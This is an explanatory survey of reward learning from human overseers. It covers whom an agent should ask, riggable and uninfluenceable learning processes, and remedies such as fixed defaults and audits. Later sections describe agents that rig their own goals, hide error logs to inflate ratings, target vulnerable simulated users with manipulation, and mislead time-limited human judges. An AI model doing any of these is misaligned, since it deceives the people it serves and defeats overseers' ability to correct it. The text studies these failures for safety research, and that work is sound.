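| +5 if right, −10 if wrong | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2 |

The agent should ask the owner when the stakes are high and the housemate when the stakes are half as high. An agent that always asked the most accurate person, or always the person who is easiest to ask, would choose the wrong person in one of these cases.

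*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) studies overseers with different, known error rates, but leaves out the cost of asking each one. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) includes these costs. In each round, the agent either chooses an option, whose reward it receives but doesn't see, or asks one overseer to compare two outcomes. It plans several steps ahead with a tree search over its beliefs, much as BAMCP++ does. In one test, the agent recommended conferences to a student and could consult three professors, whose answers ranged from random to almost perfect. It earned more reward than methods that asked for a fixed period and then stopped. It also did much better when it could choose which professor to ask than when one was assigned at random.

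A second experiment simulated a vaccine trial, with medical tests as the overseers. The middle column below shows the chance that each medical test correctly ranks a patient with a cough above one with a fever, calculated by applying the Boltzmann model to the trial's figures.

| Test | Chance of a correct comparison | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 71% | 0.006 |
| Antigen test | 96% | 0.21 |
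| PCR test | 99.8% | 0.31 |

The majority of 17 independent surveys is right about 97% of the time, slightly more often than one antigen test, for half the price. But each survey or test also takes up a round in which the agent could have treated a patient, which is worth at least 5. Counting those rounds, the 17 surveys cost at least 85, compared with about 5.2 for the antigen test and 5.3 for the PCR test. Cheap, noisy answers are therefore worth using only if the agent can collect them without delaying its other work and their errors are independent.

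In the simulated trial, the agent found the best vaccine with few tests. A program that chose treatments at random and never tested anyone scored slightly higher on average by the agent's own measure of success, but it never learned which vaccine was best. Testing was therefore not quite worthwhile within the trial, though it would be if the result also guided treatment afterwards.

A less accurate overseer can be more informative. Suppose the agent knows that application papers are more useful to the student than benchmark papers, but needs to know whether the difference is 1 point or 3. A nearly perfect professor picks the application papers almost every time either way. A professor with β = 0.5 picks them 62% of the time if the difference is 1 and 82% if it is 3, so the agent can work out the difference by asking repeatedly. This works only if the agent knows β.

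Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate β, which measures how reliably an overseer picks the better item, by asking every overseer to compare the same pair. If one picks the better item 90% of the time and another 70%, the first overseer's β is about 2.6 times the second's. The method assumes that everyone has the same preferences and differs only in accuracy. Someone with unusual preferences would look unreliable, and the agent would stop asking them. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates could exclude whole groups of people.

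Overseers who take turns can also waste time without making any mistakes. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) describes a family teaching a robot to set the table. One person teaches it where the mugs go, and another, who wasn't there, later teaches it the same thing. The paper's robot keeps track of what each teacher probably thinks it knows and corrects the most important misunderstanding. In a study with 101 people and a simulated second teacher, these corrections brought the robot's final belief closer to the true reward than either no statement or a general summary of its beliefs did. On the improvement from the participants' own teaching alone, the corrections did better than no statement but not better than the summary.

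### Overseers who are still learning

Some people give poor answers because they don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an agent that watches a person try things out, such as a film service whose user is still discovering genres. The agent sees what the person chooses but not how much they enjoy it.

The paper first assumes only that the person's average loss per choice falls towards zero, where loss is measured against always making the best choice. The agent can then do almost as well as the person by copying their previous choice. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the person loses 100 in total over 10,000 choices, the agent loses at most 101. In a task with many states, the agent copies the person's last choice in that state, and its extra loss is at most the number of states.

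But the agent can't learn the full reward function this way. Suppose someone always orders the same dish. They might like every dish equally, or they might dislike all the others. Both explanations fit the orders, so no algorithm can guarantee a good estimate of the other dishes' value, which the agent would need if the usual dish were sold out.

The agent can learn more from someone who follows the Boltzmann model and whose reward estimates gradually become accurate. This person still sometimes chooses inferior options, and chooses the better ones among them more often. The agent can estimate every reward by counting these choices, and its average error falls towards zero as long as the person keeps trying every option. The paper only conjectures how closely the agent could match this person's choice probabilities.

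An ARL agent could instead ask the diner to compare two dishes they never order. But if the diner has never tried either dish, the answer may be little better than a guess, so the agent might do better to suggest tasting both before it asks.

### When the agent can steer what it learns

In all these cases, the agent has nothing to gain from a wrong answer. That changes if its choice of what or whom to ask affects which reward function it ends up pursuing. It can then score highly by steering towards a reward that is easy to earn.

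Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it does best by asking the mother. In effect, the child has chosen its own goal, because it already knew what she would say and learned nothing from her answer.

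Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a safer learning process could have. Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the probabilities that the process gives them after h. The process is *unriggable* if

Σₕ P(h | π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The agent's actions then can't shift the expected result of learning in any direction. The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment μ determine the reward function R, and the agent merely finds out about them:

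P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

Here P(R | μ) is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on what the agent does. The same rule for learning from a parent can have both properties, one or neither, depending on what the agent believes about the parents.

| The agent's belief about the parents | Type of learning process |
|---|---|
| They agree, but it doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable |
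| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable, as the second row shows. Whichever parent the child asks, each career is equally likely. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the goal.

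An unriggable process can still have perverse results. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can reverse this goal, so that it aims for the opposing side to win. The chance that its goal will be for white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

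Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best policy. But the equivalent process may have strange reward functions, so the equivalence doesn't make the original process a sensible way to learn. In the second row of the table, for example, if both parents would say "banker", the equivalent process assigns the child one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

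The career example was tested on a small grid, where each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. Money and a stethoscope are each one step from the start, in different directions. The father is also one step away, and the mother is two steps away. Before asking either parent, an agent gives each career a probability of one half. Each agent was compared with one whose goal was fixed in advance as whatever the mother would say.

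When the parents disagreed as in the third row, the riggable agent walked to the mother and back before taking the money, and scored 9.5. The comparison agent already knew what she would say, so it went straight to the money and scored 9.9. When both parents would say "doctor", the riggable agent avoided them, and its true score was −0.1. It had calculated that taking the money without asking was worth 4.9, while asking the father and fetching the stethoscope was worth only 0.7.

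In the last case, the agent would calculate that asking makes it 4.2 worse off. Only 0.2 of that loss comes from the walk. The other 4 arises because asking changes the agent's goal, which Good's theorem assumes can't happen. A designer can therefore treat a large negative VOI, or a large positive VOI for an answer the agent can already predict, as a warning that the learning process is riggable.

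Similar behaviour can appear in language models without an explicit plan to steer the overseer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned manipulative ways to win it. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved normally with the rest. The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't show how often this happens with real people.

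### Overseers who see only part of what happened

An agent can also affect an answer by controlling what the overseer sees. Suppose an agent installs software for a user who sees only a log, and the installation works 70% of the time. If the log shows every error, the user scores each success 1 and each failure 0, for an average of 0.7. If the agent hides the error messages, every log looks clean, and a user who believes that a clean log means success 90% of the time will give every run 0.9. Hiding errors gains the agent 0.2 per run on average, though the software works no more often, and asking the user more questions only strengthens the incentive to hide them.

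*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for agents trained on human comparisons. It finds that the agent may make its work look better than it is, as in the example, or sacrifice real performance to show the overseer that it is doing well. An agent with an accurate model of what the overseer sees and believes can sometimes correct for the missing information. In other cases, different reward functions would lead to exactly the same answers, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

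Limited time has much the same effect as a limited view. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people only a few minutes to judge each of a language model's answers to difficult questions and programming problems. After training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing people that its answers were right, but no better at answering correctly.

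### Limiting the agent's influence

One remedy is to fix in advance what counts as evidence. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written there an hour ago can't change it, but one told to maximise the reward that will be there in an hour can write its own. Under the third instruction, the agent maximises the reward that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched it on, so it gains nothing by writing a new message. The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy, and the agent's goal becomes whatever it would have learned by following that policy.

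On the grid, the default was to go straight to the mother, so her answer defined the right career. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the agent with this fixed goal walked farther to ask the mother and scored 5.0 on average. The agent with the influenceable process asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 but actually scored 2.45, because his answer often differed from hers.

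This remedy requires the designer to define many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". It also leaves a poor default in place. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants to correct the agent's goal later must therefore accept some risk that the agent will influence the correction.

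A designer can also have a separate program choose the questions and whom to ask, without rewarding it for the answers. The agent then can't pick the person who will give the most convenient answer. But if the program chooses at random, it loses the benefit of asking only when an answer is likely to be useful, and if it uses the agent's own estimates of the value of information (VOI), the agent may still influence the choice. The agent's behaviour also determines which situations arise for the program to ask about.

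Audits can catch some of what remains. A second person, with more time and a full record of events, checks a random sample of the answers. If the agent has improperly influenced 2% of 10,000 answers, an audit of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one influenced answer. If it has influenced only 0.2%, the chance is 18%. Auditing the most vulnerable users more often would help only if the designer can identify them as well as the agent can.

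The auditor must also be able to recognise the problem, which is difficult if the agent controls the record. If the audit results are used in training, the agent can gain by influencing the auditor too. Williams and colleagues used other language models to filter out manipulative replies during training. This helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.
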